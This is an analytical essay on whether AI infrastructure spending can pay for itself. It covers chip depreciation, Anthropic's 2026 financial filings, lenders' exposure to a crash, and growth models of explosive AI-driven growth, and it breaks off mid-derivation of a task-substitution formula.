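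The roughly $650 billion of new spending in 2026 therefore needs to earn about $140 billion a year, before the cost of electricity and staff. If the companies kept spending at that rate, each year's investment would add another $140 billion to the annual earnings needed. The total would reach about $700 billion a year after five years, when the companies retire the first chips.

Data-centre owners can earn enough at current rents to repay their spending. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts the rent for a gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips at $15 billion a year, or $4.30 an hour for each chip. A gigawatt costs about $41 billion to build, so its owner needs only $8.8 billion a year, plus about $0.6 billion for electricity. But rents have to stay high enough for years, which depends on whether the tenants can earn enough to keep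 paying them.

### How long do chips stay useful?

Technology companies generally expect AI chips to earn revenue for five or six years, according to *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026). This estimate affects reported profits because companies spread the cost of chips over their expected life, a practice called depreciation. A company that spends $60 billion on chips deducts $10 billion from profit each year if it expects them to last six years, or $20 billion if it expects three. For the first three years, the longer estimate raises reported profit by $10 billion a year without bringing in any cash. If the chips then prove worthless, the company has to deduct the remaining $30 billion all at once.

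*AI Capex Arms Race*, an essay on a finance blog, accepts that long accounting lives may be inflating current earnings but says analysts disagree about how much. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against American housing before 2008, gives one of the highest estimates of how much Big Tech overstates its earnings, up to 42% according to Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026). Axios attributes that figure to a broader set of hidden costs, including leases that do not appear on balance sheets.

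A chip that still works can lose most of its value because newer chips do the same job more cheaply. The computing power a dollar buys has been growing by about 49% a year. If rents fell to match, a chip that earned $100 in its first year would earn $67 in its second and only $20 in its fifth. The equipment in a $100 billion project would then have to earn $31 billion in its first year, compared with $17.6 billion a year if rents stayed constant. How long the equipment lasts matters less than how quickly rents fall, because the later years bring in so little. Keeping it for eight years instead of five would only reduce the amount it must earn in the first year to $29 billion.

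Old chips cost little to run, so owners have a reason to keep using them. Each chip on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus uses about 17 cents of electricity an hour, including cooling. At the same rate of decline, an hourly rent of $4.30 would take about eight years to fall to that level. But where power is scarce, an owner may replace chips much sooner, because new ones would earn more from the same grid connection.

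The shortage of computing capacity has kept rents from falling that fast. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid a large premium for capacity at short notice. Old chips stay valuable in a shortage, so a useful life of five or six years looks reasonable today. If demand fell short of expectations, rents would fall and the chips would lose value sooner, so owners would face lower income and larger write-offs at the same time.

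### Counting the revenue once

In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $58 on computing for every $100 its customers paid. Much of the $58 went to Amazon, Google and other cloud companies, so adding Anthropic's revenue to theirs would count those payments twice. Only the $100 came from outside the AI industry, and it has to cover the cloud companies' costs, Anthropic's own costs and everyone's profits.

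Amazon's cloud division took in $45.98 billion in the third quarter, 39% more than a year earlier, and Google's cloud revenue grew by 103%, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). Amazon's yearly increase of $12.9 billion and Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17 billion add up to $29.9 billion. Amazon does not disclose how much of its cloud revenue comes from Anthropic, so up to $9.9 billion, Anthropic's whole computing bill, could be counted twice. The combined figure for the quarter is therefore between $20 billion and $30 billion, and it includes some Amazon growth unrelated to AI.

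OpenAI is harder to include because it is still private and publishes no quarterly accounts. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027.

Some of the money that Amazon and Google put into Anthropic returns to them as cloud spending, which complicates the count further. Their stakes in Anthropic also distort their profits. Ehsan reports that Amazon's second-quarter results included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from the rising value of its Anthropic stake, while Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter.

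*Reconciling enterprise AI revenue 2025*, a paper by an independent analyst, gives a central estimate of $123 billion for business spending on AI in 2025, after removing double counting. Only $63–73 billion of that rests on the strongest evidence. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were selling data-centre chips at a rate of $254 billion a year. Comparing those sales with one year of AI spending overstates the gap, because a chip bought in 2025 should earn money until about 2030.

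### The trillion-dollar gap

Bernstein and Cummings, two Stanford economists, estimate that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. The six companies would need $2.4 trillion of AI revenue over the next six years to break even, and $3.8 trillion to match the returns on their existing businesses. Bernstein and Cummings describe this as a 13- to 45-fold increase in current AI revenue, depending on when the money arrives.

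The required $2.4–3.8 trillion in AI revenue looks easier to reach when spread evenly over six years than it does as a multiple. It comes to $400–630 billion a year, two to three and a half times the companies' 2026 AI revenue, which the same estimates put at about $180 billion. The hard part is raising revenue quickly. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that, because chips lose value so fast, the companies need $520–850 billion in the next year alone, three to four and a half times this year's revenue.

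Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reports the growth that Bernstein and Cummings call for as revenue tripling or quadrupling every year for a decade. They call for growth that fast only in the first year. Tripling every year for ten years would multiply revenue about 59,000 times.

The AI revenue needed to repay the spending rises as the six companies keep building. Bernstein and Cummings expect them to spend $5.7 trillion between 2026 and 2030, which would require $13.1–18.7 trillion of AI revenue over ten years. Even the lower figure roughly equals the companies' total revenue from the past ten years. It would average $1.3 trillion a year, or about 1% of current world output.

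The gap between spending and revenue is partly a matter of timing. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the $1.2 trillion has gone into sites that could not yet earn anything. Some benefits are also hard to identify as AI revenue. When Meta uses AI to choose posts and advertisements, the benefit appears in its advertising sales. However, the estimates assume that the cost of capital will not rise much, and Peck notes that interest rates are already rising.

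Goldman Sachs's September analysis also found that the hyperscalers' AI revenue was still too low to break even on their capital spending, according to Peck, but the bank was more optimistic about eventual returns. Cummings told Axios that he also expects trillions of dollars of profits eventually, "but just not in this super-accelerated timeline". The disagreement is largely about how long the revenue will take, though a delay of a few years could still ruin an investment in chips with a five-year useful life.

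Electricity is a discouraging precedent. Only 5% of the mechanical power in American factories was electric in 1900, and the share took another 30 years to reach 80%. Factories gained most after their owners rearranged the work around electric motors. Businesses can adopt AI much faster because they can rent it over the internet, but they still have to reorganise their work around it.

### Anthropic's accounts

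Anthropic's prospectus is the clearest evidence on whether a frontier lab can pay its share of the spending. The table combines quarterly results from the amended filing, as reported in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, with computing costs reported by Sacra, Tully and EconoTimes. The first quarter's figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter's.

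| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | 1.41 | 2.06 | 1.72 |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was more than 12 times what it had been a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, emphasises that growth over the previous quarter fell from 144% to 47%. The increase in dollars shrank less sharply, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

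Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without it, the company would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion. Its own adjusted figure, which also excludes share-based pay, is $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter. Share-based pay is still a cost to the other shareholders because it reduces their portion of the company.

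The headline losses are far larger, at $23.3 billion for the third quarter and $104 billion for the first nine months. Most of this is an accounting effect of Anthropic's rising share value. The company had raised money through convertible notes, debts that turn into shares. As the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required Anthropic to record a larger debt and count the increase as a loss. Revaluing these notes and similar instruments accounted for $21.9 billion of the third-quarter loss, leaving about $1.4 billion from everything else. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

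Anthropic also publishes a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. The company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, then adds one month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. The result was about $81 billion on 31 October, up from about $71 billion a month earlier. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four gives $68 billion. A strong month raises the run rate quickly. The company warns that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

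### Bills it must pay and customers who can leave

As of its second amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic had agreed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due within 12 months of the end of September and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due from 2031 to 2045. Some contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes a minimum amount even if it uses less computing. The total excludes a further $150–175 billion of expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

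Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. Kahn reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, or roughly one dollar for every $83 it has now agreed to spend. It is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts by offering discounts.

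If Anthropic's revenue stayed at October's rate, its computing commitments for the next 12 months would take up 87% of it. The commitments then average about $117 billion a year through 2030. To cover that with half its revenue, the share computing took in the second quarter, Anthropic would need about $234 billion a year, nearly three times October's run rate. Revenue would pass that level in less than a year at the third quarter's growth rate. If growth slowed to 30% a year, reaching that level would take about four years, and the company would have to cover part of the bill from savings or new borrowing in the meantime.

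Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It then raised about $81 billion by listing its shares on 19 November, the largest stock market listing on record. Together, these sums could cover its commitments for more than two years with no revenue, although banks might try to withdraw the credit if that happened.

Anthropic's existing customers also show no sign of leaving. They were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier, according to Rijo. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. But usage-based fees can fall as fast as they rise, and Anthropic could not cut its computing bill to match.

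### What the shares now require

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. The company sold the shares for $83, and they closed the first day at just over $97. That price valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*), or 16 times its run rate. The same day, major US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about AI.

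For buyers at that price to earn 10% a year for five years without dividends, Anthropic would have to be worth about $2.1 trillion in 2031. If investors then paid 20 times its yearly profit, it would need a profit of about $105 billion. At a 30% net margin, that would take $350 billion of revenue, more than four times October's run rate. Anthropic could therefore repay the cloud companies in full and still earn these shareholders less than 10% a year.

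Shareholders will also have little power to make Anthropic put profit first. The founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must weigh shareholders' interests against its social purpose.

### Will competition take the profit?

Because training is a fixed cost, competing labs can keep cutting prices until they no longer recover it. The essay *AI Models Are the New Rebar* compares this to the airline industry, where an extra passenger costs little on a plane that is flying anyway. The world's airlines made a total net profit of $36 billion between 1945 and 2000, or 0.8% of revenue, and lost more than that in the following decade. Customers can switch between AI models even more easily than between airlines, since a programmer may need to change only two lines of code.

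Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder for AI labs to keep prices high. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed models on benchmark scores. A lab may therefore have only about three months to charge extra for a new ability. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, while the Chinese lab DeepSeek charged $0.43.

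Many customers pay more for a better model even when cheaper ones are available. Without price cuts and discounts, Anthropic's revenue would have risen by $6 billion in the third quarter, and the cuts and discounts reduced that increase by only a tenth. An error in a long programming task can cost far more than the tokens, which makes a slightly better model worth a much higher price. But customers can switch to a cheaper model once it is good enough for their task, and many cheaper models are already good enough for routine work.

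Open-weight models threaten AI labs more than they threaten data-centre owners. A company that downloads an open-weight model such as Kimi still needs chips to run it, and lower prices may lead people to use AI much more. But data-centre owners would still suffer if their largest tenants were labs that could no longer pay rent.

### Does each model earn back its cost?

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei have argued that their models cover their own costs, and that their companies lose money because they are already paying for the next, more expensive model. In a simplified example, each model earns twice its training cost in the following year, and each new model costs ten times as much to train as the last.

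| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Earnings from the last model | 0 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Company's result | −1 | −8 | −80 | 200 |

Every model makes money, but the company loses more each year until it stops building larger models in year 4. At the end of that year, its total profit is $111 billion. But if the last model earns only half its cost, the company receives $50 billion in year 4 and loses $39 billion overall. The last model costs nine times as much as the first two combined, so its loss is larger than their profit.

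The sales a lab needs to recover its research spending depend heavily on its running costs. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI's gross margin on GPT-5, the share of revenue left after computing costs, was about 30%. At that margin, OpenAI needs $3.33 of sales to recover each dollar spent on research. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a much higher margin for Anthropic, which would need only $1.18. The companies may classify their costs differently, so the real difference could be smaller.

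Anthropic's overall results are stronger evidence than either margin. In the third quarter, its revenue covered 97% of its operating costs, which include research on future models. Without the donation charge, sales of current models would have paid for all that research. However, this has been true for only two quarters. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it loses to its rivals if that fails. If that reading is right, even the investor's bet depends partly on continued technical progress.

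The other main reply to the sceptics is that labs would sell more if they had more computers. The analyst Harrison Rolfes argues in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that a shortage would force Anthropic to limit use, turn new customers away or buy more expensive capacity. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter is consistent with a shortage, though some of it may have gone to research. A shortage at today's prices does not guarantee one in 2029. Rolfes expects 2028 to 2030 to be revealing, because much more computing capacity should open then.

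### What earlier busts left behind

British railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, while the length of the network more than doubled. In the telecoms bust, the Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and did not recover until 2015. Global Crossing and WorldCom, which had built huge fibre networks, went bankrupt in 2002. The cables remained in the ground, and users needed all the spare capacity within a few years, according to an Axios newsletter.

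Bankruptcy can help users directly by lowering the cost that prices must cover. Suppose a $100 billion data centre fails and a new owner buys it for $30 billion. If the equipment has five years of use left, the new owner needs to earn $6.5 billion a year instead of $21.5 billion, and can charge customers much less because the first investors have in effect paid for most of their computing.

If AI spending slumped, customers would have less time to benefit from the leftover equipment than railway passengers had to benefit from the track. Track and fibre last for decades, but AI computing equipment may be nearly worthless in five years. A short slump could leave plenty of cheap computing for new companies, but in a long one most of the chips would become outdated. The buildings, power plants and grid connections would survive either way, as would the trained models and the methods that researchers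 discovered.

### How much would a crash hurt the economy?

A crash would reduce spending mainly because companies would order fewer data centres and households that had lost money on shares would buy less.

Goldman Sachs expected AI investment in the United States to reach 1.8% of GDP in 2026. The table assumes that half of this money pays for imported equipment, so cutting that half would mostly hurt factories abroad. It also assumes that American households reduce their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar of share value they lose, which is within the usual range of economists' estimates.

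| Cut in AI investment | Households' share losses | GDP lost through less building | GDP lost through less consumer spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $5 trillion | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 50% | $10 trillion | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 100% | $20 trillion | 0.9% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The middle case would wipe out most of a normal year's growth, and a complete halt would probably cause a recession. In all three cases, the fall in share prices would do more damage than the fall in building. The effect could be larger if laid-off workers spent less and frightened lenders made fewer loans, or smaller if the central bank lowered interest rates. Some of the money and electricity would also move to other industries.

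The Bank for International Settlements warned that disappointing returns could "turn the capex boom into a protracted investment bust" (quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Losing*). It expected many suppliers to struggle to replace lost revenue and repay their debts if the hyperscalers slowed their spending. Lenders had already become more cautious by October, when Mills (2026) reported in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* that Wall Street appeared to be reaching its limit on AI debt. But Anthropic's record listing a month later showed that shareholders were still willing to invest.

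Van Nieuwerburgh's preliminary count of $1.4 trillion in off-balance-sheet debt, half of it held by banks, gives a rough idea of what lenders could lose. If borrowers defaulted on a quarter of the debt and lenders recovered 60% of the defaulted amount, lenders would lose $140 billion, including $70 billion at banks. If borrowers defaulted on 60% and lenders recovered 40% of that, banks would lose about $250 billion. American banks alone have more than $2 trillion of equity capital, so even the worse case would not necessarily cause a crisis like 2008, but banks and credit funds that had lent heavily to a few projects could fail.

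Loans secured on chips are especially exposed to a fall in rents. Suppose a borrower finances 90% of the chips' price and repays the loan evenly over five years. If the chips lose about a third of their value each year, as they would if prices fell in line with the improvement in new chips, the borrower still owes 54% of the original price after two years, but the chips are worth only 45%. The debt exceeds the chips' value until the fourth year. Until then, the lender's main protection is the tenant's promise to keep paying, and in many cases the tenant is a lab whose own customers can leave.

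## How could AI make economic growth explosive?

AI could earn its owners trillions of dollars a year while the economy kept growing at about 3%. Electricity, cars and computers all created huge industries, yet output per person in the richest countries kept growing at about 2% a year. Economists who expect AI to be different usually argue that firms can now use their earnings to buy more machines but not more people. If AI could do people's work, firms could in effect buy workers too.

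### Why growth is steady today

Standard growth models describe output with an equation like this:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is the number of workers, and A is total factor productivity, which here stands for technology. The exponent a is about 0.3 in rich countries. Doubling capital and workers together doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 23%, because 2^0.3 is 1.23.

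*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), a plain-language summary of the longer study, uses laptops to illustrate diminishing returns. In the example, someone gives a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would benefit most, then another billion, and so on. Each billion raises output by less than the one before. After ten billion, another billion would make little difference because there would be nobody left to use them.

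Investment therefore cannot keep growth going by itself. As firms add machines, each new one adds less output, while more machines wear out every year. Eventually all the investment goes on replacements, unless the workforce grows or technology improves. In the long run:

growth of output = growth of L + (growth of A) / (1 − a)

If the workforce grows by 1% a year and technology by 1.4%, output grows by 3% and output per worker by 2%. Those are roughly the rates of the past century.

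### When output can buy workers

Now suppose that an AI system can do any job as well as a person, and that firms can buy as many of these AI workers as they can afford. Doubling capital and AI workers together doubles output, and firms can buy both, so investment no longer runs into diminishing returns. If firms divide their spending between AI workers and other capital in the best proportion, growth settles at:

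growth = s/p − w

Here s is the share of output that firms invest, and w is the share of the AI workers and other capital that wears out each year. The payback time, p, is the number of years a new AI worker takes to produce output worth its cost.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated what an AI worker might cost. Their best guess was that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they priced that much computing at about $15,000. Using 2019 figures for the US economy, their formula gives a payback time of about eight months. If the brain does ten times as much computation, which is a serious possibility, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and take 3.3 years to pay for itself. The table assumes that firms invest 20% of output.

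| Cost of an AI worker | Payback time | Growth a year if nothing wears out | Growth a year if 15% wears out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 8 months | 30% | 15% |
| $150,000 | 3.3 years | 6% | Below zero |

Wear matters more than Erdil and Besiroglu's main calculation suggests, since it treats wear as negligible. Chips that last five years and other capital that lasts twenty would together wear out at about 15% a year. At that rate, the expensive AI workers would wear out faster than they could pay for replacements, and growth would again depend on people and technology. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that investing 40% of output, as some East Asian countries have done, would allow explosive growth with the cheaper AI workers even if 30% wore out each year.

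Delays between saving money and having the equipment ready also slow growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, an average delay of two years cuts growth from 30% to 21%, though they call the effect minor.

The cost of an AI worker could be much higher or lower. The $15,000 estimate leaves out robots, and giving every AI worker a $100,000 industrial robot would lengthen the payback time to nearly three years. But if a dollar keeps buying 49% more computing power each year, a $15,000 AI worker would cost about $4,500 after three years and pay for itself in under four months.

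Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* reached a similar conclusion with a simple model in which technology improves at a given rate. At first, computers take only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and wages rise because computers make the remaining human work more productive. Later they take most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Erdil and Besiroglu report that growth in this model rises from 4.3% a year to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computing improves. The White House chapter gives Hanson's figure as 45%.

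Adding AI workers that only produce more of the same things might not make people much richer. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology. They accept that explosive growth would be much harder if AI could not also speed up research.

Even a one-off gain could count as explosive growth if it came quickly. A tenfold rise in output over nine years is growth of about 29% a year, but over 90 years it is 2.6%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than the others because firms could take decades to put AI to use.

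### Better technology makes growth accelerate

So far, growth has jumped to a higher rate and stayed there. Research can make the rate itself keep rising. Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes in this form:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

This has the same form as Whitfill and colleagues' equation for AI algorithms, but A is now technology in general, and the number of researchers, R, replaces experimental compute. δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, and β again measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

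Dividing both sides by A gives technology's growth rate, δ × R^λ / A^β. This rate falls as A rises if the number of researchers stays the same. If the number of researchers grows steadily, technology also grows steadily, at λ/β times that rate. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for λ/β in the American economy. With that estimate, a research workforce growing by 4% a year would improve technology by about 1.3% a year, and doubling the level of technology would take almost nine times as many researchers.

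AI researchers would change this, because firms could buy more of them as output grew. Suppose output, capital, AI workers and AI researchers all grow at a steady rate g. The extra capital and AI workers alone would raise output at rate g. The AI researchers would also improve technology at a rate of 0.32g, so output would grow at 1.32g. This contradicts the assumption, so no steady rate is possible. Growth would keep accelerating, which is called hyperbolic growth.

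The same test shows why growth does not accelerate today. Without AI workers, firms can buy only capital, which contributes 0.3g. Even if research effort grew with output, the total would be 0.62g, too little for growth to sustain itself. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates only if capital and AI workers contribute more than 0.68g. A shortage of land or energy, for example, would therefore have to remove nearly a third of their effect to prevent acceleration. But passing this test does not guarantee explosive growth, because growth could accelerate slowly or stop accelerating before the rate reached 30%.

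In a simple case of hyperbolic growth, an economy's growth rate doubles whenever its output doubles. If growth starts at 3% a year, the first doubling takes about 17 years, the second 8 and the third 4. Growth reaches 30% after 30 years, when output is ten times its original level. After 33 years, the equation makes output infinite.

Nobody expects output to become infinite. Ord argues that a model can describe part of a process well and then stop applying, just as exponential growth describes a population only until food runs short. Genewein and colleagues also expect frictions to slow growth into an S-shaped curve long before that point.

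Ord also shows that growth can keep accelerating without output reaching infinity by a fixed date. Output can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time taken by each turn of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. In the example above, the fifth doubling would take only one year, but a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Growth could still be explosive with a fixed delay like that, but output could not become infinite.

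In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones model automation task by task. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, automating research could raise growth or even produce a singularity, but tasks that resist improvement could keep growth low even if AI did nearly everything else. Davidson concludes from the same model that automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, so faster growth lasts only if automation continues or becomes complete.

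*Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, surveys the wider literature and finds models with very different outcomes. In some, growth slows or even turns negative. In others, it rises to a permanently higher rate or accelerates without limit. Growth theory therefore does not by itself predict an explosion. The explosive results depend on AI replacing people in nearly all work, including research, at a low enough cost.

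### Growth that follows compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models growth as coming from compute. Restrepo, a Yale economist on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do any job with enough compute and that the supply of compute keeps growing.

AI eventually takes part in all work that is essential to growth, such as producing energy or food, despite the principle that people and machines should each specialise in what they do best. If only people did an essential job, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else expanded, which would hold back the whole economy. Other work, perhaps including hospitality or the arts, may stay entirely human because growth does not depend on it.

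If all work is essential, output in Restrepo's model eventually follows this formula:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the amount of compute, H is the amount needed to replace all workers, and A is now output per unit of compute. Before AGI, people and machines multiply each other's output. This formula adds their contributions instead, so growth no longer requires more people.

At first, human workers supply almost all the "compute" in the formula. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions, the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run about 32 million AI workers, roughly one for every 100 human workers worldwide. The table starts from that ratio and increases AI compute 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip sales. It assumes that AI can already do every job, which is not true.

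| Year | AI workers per 100 people | Output growth that year | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 99% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5% | 98% |
| 2 | 6 | 4% | 94% |
| 3 | 16 | 9% | 86% |
| 4 | 39 | 20% | 72% |
| 5 | 98 | 42% | 51% |
| 6 | 244 | 74% | 29% |

Growth looks ordinary for the first two years and becomes explosive in the fifth, although the AI stays the same. But the growth in the table also requires a 244-fold increase in compute, and power shortages could slow that increase well before year 6.

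Eventually, output grows at the same rate as compute. If AI also does research, output grows faster than compute, about 1.32 times as fast if ideas become harder to find at the rate Erdil and Besiroglu use. Restrepo stresses that this need not lead to a singularity. Growth could still be explosive by the usual definition, since compute would have to grow by only about 30% a year.

Restrepo avoids a singularity by assuming that compute grows at a rate set outside the model. In Erdil and Besiroglu's account, compute grows with output. If firms spend a fixed share of output on compute and AI also does research, better technology raises output, the added output funds more compute, and growth accelerates. The two accounts therefore differ mainly on whether a richer economy can build chips and power plants faster, and less on what AI can do.

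In Restrepo's model, a person's pay depends on the cost of the compute needed to replace them. If replacing an accountant takes $20 of compute an hour, no employer will pay the accountant more than $20 an hour. People still have jobs, because their work frees compute for other uses, but their share of total income falls towards zero. Today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working, but the model's AGI economy would hardly be affected.

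Total wages would still be higher than before AGI if compute and human skill were the only scarce resources. Restrepo proves this by imagining a group of workers who leave and set up an economy without AI. They could earn their old wages there, so employers in a competitive market would have to pay them at least as much to stay. The proof fails if land or energy is also scarce, because the group would have to compete with the AI economy for it. The result also applies only to workers as a whole, so some could lose a great deal.

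### Has growth sped up before?

Davidson argues from history that a similar acceleration in growth has already happened. Ten thousand years ago, world output took about 3,000 years to double, and it now takes 20 to 30 years.

One explanation is a feedback loop between people and ideas. A better farming method feeds more people, and more people think of more improvements, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In the growth equation's terms, more output led to more workers because extra food let more children survive.

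The loop broke in the richer countries in about 1880, when families began having fewer children as they became wealthier. New ideas still made people richer, but no longer produced more people. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as the theory predicts. AI workers would restore that link, because more output would again produce more minds.

Davidson describes evidence for this explanation from the economist Michael Kremer. By about 10,000 BCE, rising seas had cut off five regions from one another: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, near Tasmania. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in exactly the same order as their original populations. The two rankings would match by chance only once in 120 times. But the regions with larger populations also had more land and natural resources, which could explain part of the pattern.

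The evidence that growth accelerated smoothly is weaker. Estimates of ancient output are too uncertain to rule out constant growth between 5000 BCE and 1500. Most papers on long-run growth instead describe a single change around the Industrial Revolution, such as a shift to production methods that relied less on farmland. A single jump gives less reason to expect another than smooth acceleration would, though another is still possible.

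Extrapolating the long trend also gives implausible dates. The economist David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic curve to output since 10,000 BCE, and his model gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. But models of this kind typically imply that growth is already about 7% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. When Davidson adjusted for this, the projected date was about 40 years later.

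One objection is that growth in the richest countries has been steady for more than a century and seems to have slowed over the past 20 years. Davidson replies that a pause of this length is weak evidence against another acceleration, because growth also appears to have risen until about the year 1, slowed for the next thousand years and then accelerated again. Growth of 30% a year has never happened, but that doesn't make it impossible, since 3% would have looked impossible in 1400. The fastest growth of any large economy, China's 10% a year, came mostly from adopting technology that other countries already had.

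A better reply is that the theory explains why growth has been steady. The number of researchers has grown while ideas have become harder to find, and the two effects have roughly cancelled out. On this view, the steady growth of the past century depended on a growing population, and it should slow as population growth slows unless AI adds to the workforce. Davidson gives this explanation of recent growth a probability of about 75%. The case for explosive growth can be made without evidence from ancient history, because it also follows from models built to explain growth since 1900. However, no one has been able to test those models in an economy that can add workers by buying AI systems.

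### How likely do economists think it is?

Davidson estimates that the probability of explosive growth this century is more than 10%. This combines a more than 30% chance that AI becomes capable enough in time with a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. Both of those chances are lower limits, and an appendix gives an overall probability of about 30%. Davidson also thinks there is at least a 25% chance that the world economy will be doubling only every 50 years or so by 2100.

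Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is "about as likely as not" (33–66%) if AI can do nearly all work this century, and they consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. They examined nine objections, including regulation, resource shortages and slow automation, and judged that each probably would not stop explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu rate five obstacles "unlikely" to stop explosive growth (a 10–33% chance each) and four "very unlikely" (1–10% each). Together, the nine could still be likely to stop it. If the five each had a 20% chance of stopping explosive growth, the four each had a 5% chance, and all nine were independent, the chance that none of them would stop it would be only about 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu reach a higher figure because they think the obstacles are related. AI capable enough to overcome one would probably be better at overcoming the others.

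The two participants in Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?* disagree even more. One gives explosive growth a 65% chance once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, and the other gives it 10–20% once AI is in use throughout the economy. Much of their disagreement would therefore remain even if they knew when such AI would arrive.

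## What could keep growth slow even if AI becomes very capable?

Growth models predict an explosion only if AI can replace people in nearly all the work that growth needs. If some of that work stays slow, it can hold back the whole economy, however fast the rest becomes. The economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people now have 100 million times more transistors in a desktop computer than they had in the 1970s. Nobody has become 100 million times more productive, partly because people still have to decide what to calculate.

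### A restaurant where cooking is free

Economists often describe an economy as a set of tasks that combine to produce output:

Y = (w₁X₁^m + w₂X₂^m + …)^(1/m), where m = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task done, and the weights w₁ and w₂ give each task's importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

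Suppose a restaurant has two equally important tasks, cooking and serving, with half the staff on each. If σ is ½, then m is −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 / (½/X₁ + ½/X₂)

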